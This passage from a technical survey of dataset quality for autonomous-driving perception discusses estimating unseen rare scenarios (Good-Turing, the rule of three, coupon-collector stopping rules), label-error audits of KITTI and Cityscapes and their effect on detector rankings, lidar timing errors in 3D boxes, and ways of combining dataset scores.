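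Xu and colleagues say that these scenes occur with a frequency of less than 0.03 percent. They automatically searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for 11 categories, including construction, cut-ins and debris, and kept 6,888 miles, or 0.11 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, which leaves roughly one mile in 3,100. The 0.03 percent is therefore the combined share of all the selected driving in that sample, not a cut-off for individual scenes. One type of event in the set, such as a scooter falling in front of the car, may be far rarer than 0.03 percent, and another may be more common on the road than the figure suggests.

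Some of the search criteria describe dangerous or difficult situations, such as aggressive cut-ins and pedestrians who are hard to see, but one is merging on a freeway, which human drivers do every day.

The researchers compared WOD-E2E with other datasets by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score front-camera footage for rarity from 0 to 100. The instructions defined four tiers by complexity, risk and long-tail factors, so the score mixes several of the properties in the first table. The top tenth of WOD-E2E averaged about 93, and the dataset scored above the others throughout the ranking. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had also used Gemini to search for scenes in one of the categories. The results show that WOD-E2E has many scenes that Gemini rates as unusual, but not how often such scenes occur.

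An analyst also cannot tell from a search with fixed criteria how much it missed. Estimating that requires the raw recordings, because the methods below depend on frequencies that selection changes.

### The chance that the next scenario is new

As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) remarks, people easily mistake types they have not observed for types that do not exist. Biologists faced this problem with animal species, and Fisher, Corbet and Williams showed that the species caught only a few times carry information about those not caught at all. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple estimate in 1953:

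$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent scenarios in the dataset, $f_1$ is the number of categories that appear exactly once (singletons), and $\hat{M}$ is the estimated share of real traffic in categories missing from the dataset. If 40 categories appear once in 10,000 scenarios, the next scenario has about a 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent, chance of belonging to a new category.

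To see why, take one scenario out of the dataset and pretend that it is the next to arrive. It would be new only if its category had no other example, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 scenarios. *Forking* (2026) states the mathematics compactly. A category with frequency $p_k$ appears exactly once in $n$ scenarios with probability $n\,p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. Adding these up over all categories and dividing by $n$ gives

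$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is a category's frequency times the probability that it is absent from $n-1$ scenarios. The sum is therefore almost exactly the expected share of traffic in missing categories, because the difference between 9,999 and 10,000 scenarios is negligible.

The formula requires no assumption about how common the categories are. It is unreliable in small samples, a problem that *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) has to work around. Even with 10,000 scenarios, there could easily have been 30 or 50 singletons by chance instead of 40, making the estimate 0.3 or 0.5 percent.

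The estimate does not give the number of missing categories. A share of 0.4 percent could consist of 40 categories with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 each, or 4,000 categories with a frequency of 1 in a million each. Koopman (2018) illustrates why this matters with a vehicle that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, each will appear about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and developers may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, only 1 percent of them will appear in the same test. Fixing those would improve the rate to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

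Testers would meet about 1,000 surprises in either case, but they could tell the cases apart by looking for repeats. With 100 kinds, almost certainly none would have appeared exactly once. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind so far, and the Good-Turing estimate of the share of future surprises that will be of unseen kinds would be 99 percent. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a long tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be unaffordable.

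The choice of categories affects this estimate as much as it affects coverage. With a feature tree like that of Schallau and colleagues, an analyst can list every defined class that never occurred. Estimating what the definitions leave out requires software or a person able to recognise something as new. If software tags a kangaroo as "animal", the kangaroo does not count as a new category. Tagging errors can raise the estimate, because a false tag can create a combination that appears only once. An analyst should therefore check the 40 singletons before quoting the 0.4 percent.

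Very fine categories leave most of the data thinly covered. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good-Turing idea from missing categories to those with fewer than a chosen number of examples, and tests it on data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities by tilt and intensity produced 78 observed states. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. The result measures thin coverage but leaves out missing states, because it was calculated from observed frequencies, in which an unseen state has a share of zero.

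### An event that never appears

If a particular event, such as a car driving the wrong way on a motorway, occurs in a fraction $p$ of scenarios, the probability that a dataset of $n$ independent scenarios doesn't include it is $(1-p)^n$. For example, a dataset of 10,000 scenarios has a 37 percent chance of missing an event that occurs in 1 in 10,000 scenarios ($0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$).

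To get an upper limit on the frequency of an event that never appeared, the engineer can ask how common it could be and still have a 5 percent chance of being absent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 scenarios, this 95 percent upper limit is 0.03 percent. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. It also gave the earlier limit of 3 percent for 100 test runs without a failure.

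The limit applies only to a single event that the engineer named in advance. Suppose traffic includes 1,000 kinds of unusual event, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. About 368 of them will be absent from the dataset. Each is well below the 0.03 percent limit, but together they make up 3.7 percent of traffic. About 368 others will appear once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 368/10,000, which matches the 3.7 percent that is missing.

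### The coupon-collector argument

Hauer and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They based it on the coupon collector's problem, which is to calculate how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set at least once. Here the items are scenario types, and the researchers use each type's share of the recordings as its probability. To allow for a type nobody has seen, they add a hypothetical one with frequency $p_{\text{new}}$ and scale the others down. A program then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times. $S$ is the number of draws that is enough in 95 percent of the runs. If a dataset has more than $S$ scenarios and no new type has turned up, they regard the list as complete down to frequency $p_{\text{new}}$.

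They tested the method on four lists of frequencies, of which they had invented three and based the "basic city" list on American driving data. The table gives $S$ for each:

| List | Types | $p_{\text{new}}$ = 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic highway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Extended highway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Basic city | 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
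| Extended city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most results are close to $3/p_{\text{new}}$, the value given by the rule of three, because the hypothetical type is usually the rarest and so the last to appear. The two highway results in the last column are 11 percent higher than this, and the paper does not explain why. The extended city list has fifteen known types with frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, so the wait for all of them to appear determines the result unless the hypothetical type is rarer still.

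With a stricter threshold of 99 percent, the extended highway list requires 46,561 scenarios for a hypothetical type that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios. Hauer and colleagues conclude that 50,000 scenarios include every type at least that common with a probability of 99 percent. That claim is too strong because the simulation includes only one hypothetical type. A single type at 1 in 10,000 has a 0.7 percent chance of being missing from 50,000 scenarios, but if there are 100 such types, the chance that at least one is missing is about 49 percent. The result also depends on $p_{\text{new}}$, which the researchers admit is difficult to choose. At 1 in 100,000, the same list would require 512,982 scenarios.

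A more recent application, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025), uses a neural network to sort three-second scenes from highD into categories. With $p_{\text{new}}$ at 1 in 1,000, $S$ was 3,853 for 64 categories, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253. Roßberg and colleagues see a contradiction with the earlier finding that the number of types hardly matters, but the rarest category probably explains the increase, as in the extended city list. The training data contained 9,841 scenes, so a category with one member has an estimated frequency of 1 in 9,841, and three times 9,841 is about 29,500, close to $S$ for 128 categories. By this criterion, a dataset with even one such category can never count as complete, because it would need to be about three times its own size.

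The frequencies in that study also differ from those on the road because the researchers balanced the data to include about as many lane changes to the left and to the right as scenes in which the driver stayed in lane.

### When recordings are not independent

All these calculations assume that each scenario comes from a random moment on a random road, but real datasets contain many scenarios from the same drive. Suppose 10,000 scenarios come from 200 drives of 50 scenarios each, and none shows fog. If the weather stays the same throughout each drive, the dataset contains only 200 independent observations of it. The upper limit for the share of foggy drives is then 3/200, or 1.5 percent, which is 50 times the limit for 10,000 independent scenarios. Whether a dog runs into the road depends little on the rest of the drive, so the dataset may contain close to 10,000 independent observations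 for that event.

For example, de Gelder and colleagues extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from HighD, but these scenarios are strongly dependent. They come from six places, so they show only six road layouts. Each vehicle also served in turn as the ego vehicle, so a lorry that brakes sharply can appear in the scenarios of several vehicles around it.

Repetition harms the Good-Turing estimate in particular because it removes singletons, the categories that appear exactly once. If every scenario entered the dataset twice, there would be no singletons and the estimate would be zero. *Just Wing It* (2024) presents a corrected version for sequences in which each observation depends on the one before, where the ordinary estimate is biased. Its error bound depends on the length of the sequence divided by its mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting point continues to affect later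 observations. If conditions take 50 scenarios to change, 10,000 scenarios provide about as much information as 200 independent ones.

An analyst can make a similar correction by leaving out a whole drive at a time instead of a single scenario, and counting the scenarios whose category appears in no other drive. Suppose that, besides the 40 singletons, 30 categories each appear several times but in only one drive, and together contain 150 scenarios. The estimate then rises from 0.4 percent to 190/10,000, or 1.9 percent.

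This correction still reflects only the kind of driving that was recorded. Hauer and colleagues point out that more recording in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in mountains. If all 200 drives took place on flat roads, each drive the analyst removes will resemble the other 199, and the estimate may be low even for a vehicle about to enter service in the Alps.

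## Scoring the labels

Label-quality scores estimate how common labelling mistakes are in a dataset. Even a dataset that contains every scenario an engineer wants can have these mistakes. If a cyclist appears in an image but not in its labels, training on that image teaches the detector to treat the cyclist as background, and testing on it counts a correct detection as a false alarm.

### Missing, misplaced and misclassified objects

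Labels for object detection usually consist of a box around each object and a class, such as "car". An object's label can be missing, its box can be in the wrong place, or its class can be wrong. To find these errors, researchers compare the labels with a second, more careful set and measure how far the boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

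$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 20 pixels wide and an annotator places it 10 pixels too far to the right. The IoU is then 10/30, or 0.33. The same mistake on a car's box 100 pixels wide gives 90/110, or 0.82. A fixed IoU threshold is therefore stricter for narrow objects, which include most distant pedestrians.

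Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated two driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. They classify the differences between old and new labels by overlap:

| Error | Rule |
|---|---|
| Missing | The new labels contain an object that no old box overlaps by more than 0.1 |
| Misplaced | An old box overlaps the new one by more than 0.1 but at most 0.5 |
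| Wrong class | The boxes overlap by more than 0.7, but their classes differ |

These limits are conventions, and changing them moves errors from one row to another. An unlabelled pedestrian in a crowd can count as misplaced because a neighbour's box overlaps the pedestrian's own. Two boxes with different classes and an overlap of 0.6 do not count as an error.

Old labels can also mark objects that do not exist, and the new set can be incomplete. In KITTI, 849 old boxes had no counterpart among the new ones. Experts reviewed them and accepted 594 as real objects that the re-annotation had missed, rejecting the other 255.

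### Annotator agreement and soft labels

Annotators cannot label some objects with certainty. A dark shape at the roadside 80 metres away may be a person or a post, and a small van looks much like a large car. Most datasets store one class for each object and do not record this uncertainty. A soft label instead records the share of annotators who chose each class. If 8 of 11 people choose "pedestrian", 2 choose "cyclist" and 1 cannot tell, the soft label is 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09.

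Eleven answers give only a rough estimate. If 9 of 11 people choose "pedestrian", the 95 percent interval for the share of all annotators who would do so runs from 52 to 95 percent. In an earlier study of pedestrians in KITTI, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* by Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), the intervals were 0.41 wide on average with 11 answers per box and 0.24 wide with about 48, but the time spent on each box rose from 38 to 125 seconds. The fastest method, which asked 11 people only "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed, because chance alone pushed many boxes across the line between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian".

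Annotators can also agree because they share a bias. In the 2026 study, the annotators saw a proposed class for each box, and people tend to accept a plausible proposal. To measure this effect, Penquitt and colleagues had other annotators label 1,000 objects from each driving dataset without a proposal, which took about twice as long. In Cityscapes, the proposed class's share of the votes was 6.1 percentage points higher when annotators could see the proposal. A statistical correction reduced the difference only to 5.5 points. There was no such increase in KITTI.

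Three experts then rated about 200 KITTI objects as clearly, possibly or not a member of the proposed class. The soft labels from eleven paid annotators fell into the same group as the experts' average for 68 percent of the objects. A single expert agreed with that average 74 percent of the time. This comparison favours the experts, because each expert's own rating was part of the average.

### Estimating an error rate from a sample

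Nobody needs to relabel a whole dataset to estimate how many labels are wrong. An expert can check a random sample and report the share of errors with a confidence interval. Penquitt and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula when errors are rare:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

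Here $n$ is the number of labels checked, $\hat{p}$ is the share with errors, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. In a sample of 200 original KITTI labels, an expert found 5 (2.5 percent) with a class that was certainly wrong, which gives an interval of 1.1 to 5.7 percent. The interval for the new labels was about the same, so the audit cannot show which set has more accurate classes. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many labels.

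Checking a sample of existing labels cannot reveal unlabeled objects, so reviewers have to search whole images for them. For KITTI, experts searched 600 random images and counted 5,908 visible objects, of which 41.5 percent had no original label, with a stated margin of ±1.3 percentage points.

That margin is too small because the formula treats the 5,908 objects as independent, and an image with one unlabelled car in the distance often has several. If the sample carries only as much information as 1,500 independent objects, the margin is 2.5 points. Each expert also searched different images, so the audit doesn't measure how much experts would disagree about what counts as visible. Neither problem casts doubt on the main result, since the new labels missed 11.6 percent in the same audit. The margin would matter when comparing two label sets that were a few points apart.

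### The re-annotation of KITTI

KITTI, published in 2012, has 7,481 images with public labels. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled them in three stages. In the first, three annotators looked at each image once for each of seven classes and marked every object, even doubtful ones, with a point. Each could see the points already placed and added any that were missing. In the second stage, two annotators drew or corrected a box around each marked object. In the third, at least 11 annotators chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". Unclear boxes went to more annotators, and experts removed duplicates and looked for objects everyone had missed.

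Based on the average time reported for each step, the work on KITTI took about 750 hours, or six minutes per image, not counting the extra votes and expert checks. An object entered the final set if more than half of its votes were for the same class.

The number of labelled objects rose 60 percent, from 39,597 to 63,348. Cars increased from 28,742 to 46,984, pedestrians from 4,487 to 7,381, and sitting people from 222 to 1,030. Under the overlap rules, 22,710 objects had been missing from the original labels, equal to 57.4 percent of the original label count. The audit's 41.5 percent is instead a share of all visible objects.

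Most of the missing objects are small, and many are in regions that KITTI's makers marked as "don't care" and deliberately left unlabelled. The next table adds up the counts that Penquitt and colleagues give for the two parts of the dataset. The percentages are relative to all 39,597 original labels.

| Missing objects counted | Whole image | Outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, more than half of votes | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
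| At least 25 pixels tall, more than half of votes | 4,530 (11.4%) | 1,865 (4.7%) |
| At least 40 pixels tall, more than half of votes | 1,179 (3.0%) | 545 (1.4%) |
| At least 40 pixels tall, at least 80% of votes | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

About 71 percent of the missing objects are in "don't care" regions. Leaving them unlabelled was a decision about the dataset's scope, and a developer who follows the dataset's rules will ignore those regions too. The 57.4 percent figure is therefore a better measure of how much visible traffic the labels leave out than of how careless the original annotators were.

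The 2.4 percent figure, for large objects that annotators agreed on, understates the share of large objects that are missing, because it divides the number of large missing objects by all the original labels, large and small. The size limit also excludes pedestrians that a car would need to detect. With KITTI's camera, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears less than 40 pixels tall beyond about 31 metres, but a car travelling at 70 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop.

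The filter also changes which error is most common. Penquitt and colleagues call missing objects the main source of label errors in all four datasets. Under the stricter rules, however, KITTI has 2,174 misplaced boxes and only 961 missing ones, so misplaced boxes are the bigger concern for work on nearby objects in that dataset.

Label error rates differ greatly between datasets, even when both show German streets, so a rate measured on one is little guide to another. Relabelling increased the number of objects in Cityscapes by only 5.1 percent, and experts found 11.1 percent of visible objects unlabelled in its original validation set. The number of labelled bicycles rose by 59 percent, partly because the original annotators had labelled some rows of parked bicycles as groups. The number of labelled cars fell by 13 percent, mainly because doubtful ones did not win a majority of votes.

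The 2025 study found that 18 to 49 percent of the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images had missing or misplaced labels, depending on the minimum size, the agreement required and the treatment of "don't care" regions. A label error rate is therefore hard to interpret without these three settings.

### What better labels do to test results

Errors in test labels can raise or lower a detector's score. Suppose 100 pedestrians are visible but only 60 are labeled. If a detector finds all 100, the 40 unlabeled ones count as false alarms, so its precision is 60 percent. A detector that has learned from similar labels to find only the labeled 60 gets a perfect score. With complete labels, the first detector would get a perfect score and the second would have a recall of 60 percent.

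Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on the old and new labels. They had trained three (RT-DETR-L, YOLOv8-L and Faster R-CNN) on the old labels of each driving dataset. The other three, which find objects from a written class name, had no such training. The table gives average precision in percent, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The new labels here include only objects with at least 80 percent of the votes.

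| Detector | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, old labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

The new labels changed the detectors' rankings more on KITTI and Cityscapes than on the two photograph collections, where only close competitors changed places. On KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first. On Cityscapes, it moved from fourth to second, while RT-DETR-L fell from first to third. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, but a developer choosing a detector for a vehicle could have picked a different one with the new labels.

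Missing objects cannot be the whole cause of YOLOv8-L's 48-point fall on KITTI. Few large objects were missing, yet the detector's score on large objects fell from 77.5 to 41.9, while Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5. The two sets of labels must also differ in how they place boxes or assign classes. Penquitt and colleagues found no published labelling rules for KITTI and wrote their own after inspecting the images, so some of these differences may reflect different but reasonable conventions.

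Retraining supports this explanation. When the researchers trained YOLOv8-L on the new KITTI labels, its score rose by 27.5 points on the new labels and fell by 43.4 on the old ones. Each version did best on the kind of labels it was trained on. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that judging the trained models independently would require a third set of labels or another task.

Grounding DINO's improvement is better evidence for the new labels, because it was trained on neither set. It could still score higher on the new labels just because its original training data used similar box conventions, rather than because the labels are more accurate. None of the six detectors drove a vehicle in these tests, so the results show how much a test score depends on the labels, but not which detector would be safer.

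### Automatic search for label errors

Relabelling everything is expensive, so developers use software to flag possible errors for people to check. They usually run a detector on the images and compare its output with the labels. If the detector finds a car where the labels have none, either the detector or the annotator is wrong. Reviewing every disagreement is impractical. In the 2026 study, only 1.8 percent of Grounding DINO's unmatched detections on KITTI pointed to a real label error.

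Published methods for finding label errors aim to rank real errors first. MetaDetect trains a second model to estimate whether each detection is correct. ObjectLab combines the detector's confidence with a score for how trustworthy the image's labels look overall. Loss inspection uses the penalty that the detector's loss function assigns to each object. Penquitt and colleagues compared these methods with a simpler one that sorts unmatched detections by the detector's own confidence. The table shows each method's best F1 score, in percent, on real label errors.

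| Method | KITTI, all errors | KITTI, large and clear errors | Cityscapes, all errors | Cityscapes, large and clear errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 59.3 | 28.8 | 34.2 | 28.8 |
| ObjectLab | 36.9 | 25.4 | 29.7 | 24.4 |
| MetaDetect | 24.3 | 40.7 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| Loss inspection | 22.9 | 7.2 | 26.0 | 16.4 |

Sorting by confidence beat all three specialised methods when all errors were counted. On KITTI, 57 percent of its suggestions were right and it found 62 percent of the errors. When only large and clear errors were counted, MetaDetect did clearly better than sorting by confidence on KITTI, but worse on Cityscapes. Loss inspection was at a disadvantage throughout because it works only with a different detector, Cascade R-CNN.

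The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the choice of method. When the researchers sorted detections by confidence, the score for all KITTI errors was 59.3 with Grounding DINO but 29.3 with Cascade R-CNN. They had trained Cascade R-CNN on the labels under inspection, and it had probably learned to leave out the same objects as the annotators. A developer looking for missing labels would therefore do well to start with a detector that was not trained on the labels being checked.

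No ranking can recover an object that the detector fails to report. In the 2025 study, 330 pedestrians were missing or misplaced under one strict set of rules. One detector proposed at most 186 of them, and another at most 260. Under looser rules, up to 66 percent of the errors were never proposed. The same weakness limits SCOUT and Jiang and colleagues' search for rare objects.

Another approach is to train a network on deliberate mistakes. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) randomly deleted some existing labels, changed the class of others and added labels for objects that were not there. They then trained a network to find these changes using the image, the altered labels and another model's predictions. It beat earlier methods at finding artificial errors on almost every measure, and the work led to the release of a set of 459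 real label errors in Cityscapes.

The 2026 comparison did not include this network, so the two results do not contradict each other. The network's training examples differ from real mistakes in an important way, because for Cityscapes the researchers altered only objects covering at least 800 pixels, whereas real omissions are mostly small objects. Penquitt and colleagues reported in 2026 that error-finding methods that had done well on artificial errors struggled with real ones.

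### Boxes fitted to the wrong instant

People who check labels against an image or a cloud of laser points can also approve a misplaced box. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, but most datasets give all the boxes in a scan a single time. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) moves 3 metres during the scan. If the laser hits the car 35 milliseconds before the box's official time, a box drawn tightly around the points is about a metre behind where the car was at that time. Every annotator would still agree on the box because it fits the points.

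*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) looked for this error in the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes and in private data from a truck manufacturer. For each vehicle, the paper's software estimates position, direction, speed, turning rate and acceleration at every labelled moment. It uses these estimates to shift each laser point to where it would have been at the box's official time. It then searches for a physically plausible path that keeps the boxes tight around the shifted points.

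The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres away from the corrected ones. Most of the error was along the direction of travel. Three standard deviations came to 1.36 metres lengthwise and 0.55 metres sideways in Argoverse 2, and to 2.54 and 1.19 metres in MAN TruckScenes. The error grew with the vehicle's speed but not with its distance from the sensors. The boxes tended to be too far forward in Argoverse 2, where the laser points come after the official time, and too far back in the other two datasets. This is strong evidence for the timing explanation, since errors from random carelessness would not depend on speed or fall mostly in one direction.

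The accuracy of the corrections is less certain. The corrected boxes contained 17.5 to 30.5 percent more of the shifted points than the originals, but the software had searched for boxes that would contain as many of these points as possible. An independent check would need the vehicles' true positions, for example from precise satellite receivers on board.

To estimate the effect on test results, Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors of the size they had measured to the Argoverse 2 validation labels. The average precision of a published detector, VoxelNeXt, fell from 30.5 to 26.0, and its average position error rose from 0.46 to 0.65 metres. The loss of 4.5 points is about twice the 2.3 points by which VoxelNeXt had beaten the previous leading detector, FSD, so label errors can change a score by more than the differences people use to rank detectors. The experiment does not show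 that this ranking is wrong, because the researchers did not test FSD on the altered labels, and it might have lost as much.

Several features of the study limit how far its numbers apply. The researchers corrected only ten sequences from each dataset because the computation is slow. For Argoverse 2, they chose the ten with the fastest traffic, and they measured errors only for objects moving at 3 metres per second or more. Applying that spread of errors to a full validation set, which includes slow and parked vehicles, probably exaggerates the effect. The study also injected random errors, whereas the real ones mostly point the same way. A detector trained on labels that are consistently too far forward can learn the same shift without scoring lower in the test, even though its vehicle would misjudge where other cars are.

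Developers can look for this fault only if the dataset records when the laser captured each point. Most of the other public datasets that Justo Miro and colleagues considered lack some of the information their method needs.

### Weighting errors by danger

The rates so far count every label equally. An unlabelled pedestrian 10 metres ahead and an unlabelled parked car 60 metres away on a side street each add one error, though only the pedestrian is likely to affect what the vehicle should do. Researchers have proposed ways to weight such errors, mostly for detectors, but the same weights could apply to labels.

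*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) assigns each object a weight that is higher if the object is more likely to affect the vehicle's behaviour. As *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains, the weight combines scores for distance, for whether the object is on a collision course, and for the time until a collision. The usual share of objects found then becomes a share of the total weight. For labels, the matching score would be

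$$\text{Weighted missing rate} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missing}} \kappa_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{all}} \kappa_i}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the weight of object $i$. Suppose a dataset shows 100 objects, of which 5 are close to the vehicle's path and have a weight of 0.9 each, while the other 95 have a weight of 0.05. A set of labels that omits 20 of the distant objects has a missing rate of 20 percent by count and 11 percent by weight. A set that omits 2 of the close ones has rates of 2 and 19 percent. The order of the two sets reverses.

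A weight can also have a physical meaning. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid hitting it. If both road users would otherwise keep a constant speed, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,t_{\text{react}})}$$

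where $R$ is the distance, $\Delta v$ the closing speed and $t_{\text{react}}$ the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. For a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, a stationary object 10 metres ahead requires 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. At 50 metres it requires 1.1 m/s². Kaul and colleagues treat anything below 2 m/s² as safe. By that standard, 70 to 84 percent of the objects that three detection systems missed in the nuScenes dataset were harmless.

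Many of the remaining misses are false alarms. The method first checks whether a collision is possible, but it ignores lanes and road edges, so it can give a high score to an oncoming car on the far side of the road. About 90 percent of the missed cars rated as critical or worse were outside the vehicle's path, and half of them were more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to select cases to examine, but advise against using them to certify safety.

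Pedestrians need different treatment because they can change direction at any moment. *EPSM* (2025) surrounds each pedestrian with a circular danger zone whose diameter in metres is eight times the pedestrian's speed in metres per second, or 12 metres at a brisk walk of 1.5 metres per second. It also accounts for how severe a collision would be. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a dataset that labels each object by how important it is to perceive, given how it moves. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) uses similar weights during training to penalise the network more for missing an endangered pedestrian.

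Any such weight depends on the speed and path of the vehicle that made the recording. A pedestrian 30 metres ahead is not an immediate hazard for a vehicle moving slowly through a car park, but is for one travelling at 70 km/h, and a developer may use the same image to test a system for either situation. A label score for a particular ODD would have to use weights calculated for the speeds in that ODD.

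Label errors can also distort the danger scores. Kaul and colleagues, who use Argoverse 2 as one of their two datasets, compare detections with existing labels, so if a detector correctly reports an unlabelled car, they count it as a false detection and penalise the detector for unnecessary braking. They also count a detection as a match only if its centre is within 2 metres of the label's. If a label were 2.5 metres out of place, a perfect detection would count as both a missed car and a false detection, both perhaps directly ahead. A person should therefore check the labels behind the most dangerous-looking errors before attributing those errors to the detector.

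## Combined scores for a whole dataset and the requirements of standards

Measuring coverage, representativeness, rarity and label quality gives a developer several scores for one dataset. A company choosing between two datasets, or an authority deciding whether to accept one, may want a single score. Analysts usually calculate it as a weighted average, multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results, with weights that sum to 1.

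### What averaging does

Suppose dataset A scores 0.9 for coverage, 0.4 for representativeness and 0.9 for label quality, while dataset B scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. Which one is better depends on the weights:

| Weights (coverage, representativeness, labels) | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.700 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.650 | 0.750 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.750 |

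A's lead over B is $0.3w_C - 0.4w_R + 0.1w_L$, where $w_C$, $w_R$ and $w_L$ are the weights for coverage, representativeness and labels. With equal weights, the two datasets score the same. Anyone who prefers one dataset can therefore choose weights that favour it.

The ranking of A and B should depend partly on what the dataset is for. Training data need not be representative of real driving, so a developer could reasonably give representativeness a low weight and train on A. Representativeness matters much more for a test set meant to estimate a failure rate on the road, so B is the better choice there unless the testers can reweight A's results.

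Averaging also counts a difference of 0.1 on one scale as equal to a difference of 0.1 on another. The evenly divided test suite in the earlier example had a total variation distance of 0.45 from real traffic and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.20 (base 2). Subtracting each from 1 gives a representativeness score of 0.55 or 0.80, depending on the measure. In an equally weighted average of three scores, the choice of measure alone changes the result by 0.08.

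A score's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence on the ranking. If label accuracy lies between 0.95 and 0.99 in every dataset compared, while coverage ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, coverage will almost always decide the order, even with equal weights. An analyst can rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 across the group, but then adding one very bad dataset changes the other datasets' scores.

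An average lets a good score compensate for a bad one, which is its most serious problem for safety. Accurate labels on daytime images do not make up for a lack of night images in a detector's training data. A geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, limits this compensation. It gives A 0.69 and B 0.73, and falls to zero if any score is zero. But it still allows some compensation and still needs weights.

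### Minimum thresholds and separate scores

When each score has a required minimum, a high score cannot make up for one that falls below its minimum. If every score must be at least 0.5, A fails and B passes, however good A's labels are. The choice of minimums matters as much as the choice of weights, since minimums of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 would pass A and fail B. But minimums are easier to question than weights because each one is a separate claim. An engineer can ask why 0.3 is enough for representativeness, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that a weight of 0.25 is wrong.

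Measurement error matters most when a score is close to a threshold. In the audit of 200 KITTI labels described earlier, 97.5 percent had no definite class error, with an interval from 94.3 to 98.9 percent. If the minimum were 95 percent, the estimate would pass but the lower end of the interval would fail. A cautious rule would apply the threshold to the lower end, which would also reward developers for checking more labels, since a larger sample usually narrows the interval.

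A profile reports the separate scores side by side. It clearly ranks one dataset above another only when that dataset is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, in which case it also has the higher weighted average for any set of positive weights. Neither A nor B meets this condition, and a profile shows the trade-off between them. For safety decisions, a profile with justified minimums is more useful than an average because it shows which shortage the developer has to fix. An average is better suited to rough sorting, such as deciding which of fifty archives to examine first.

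### How the S-Score works

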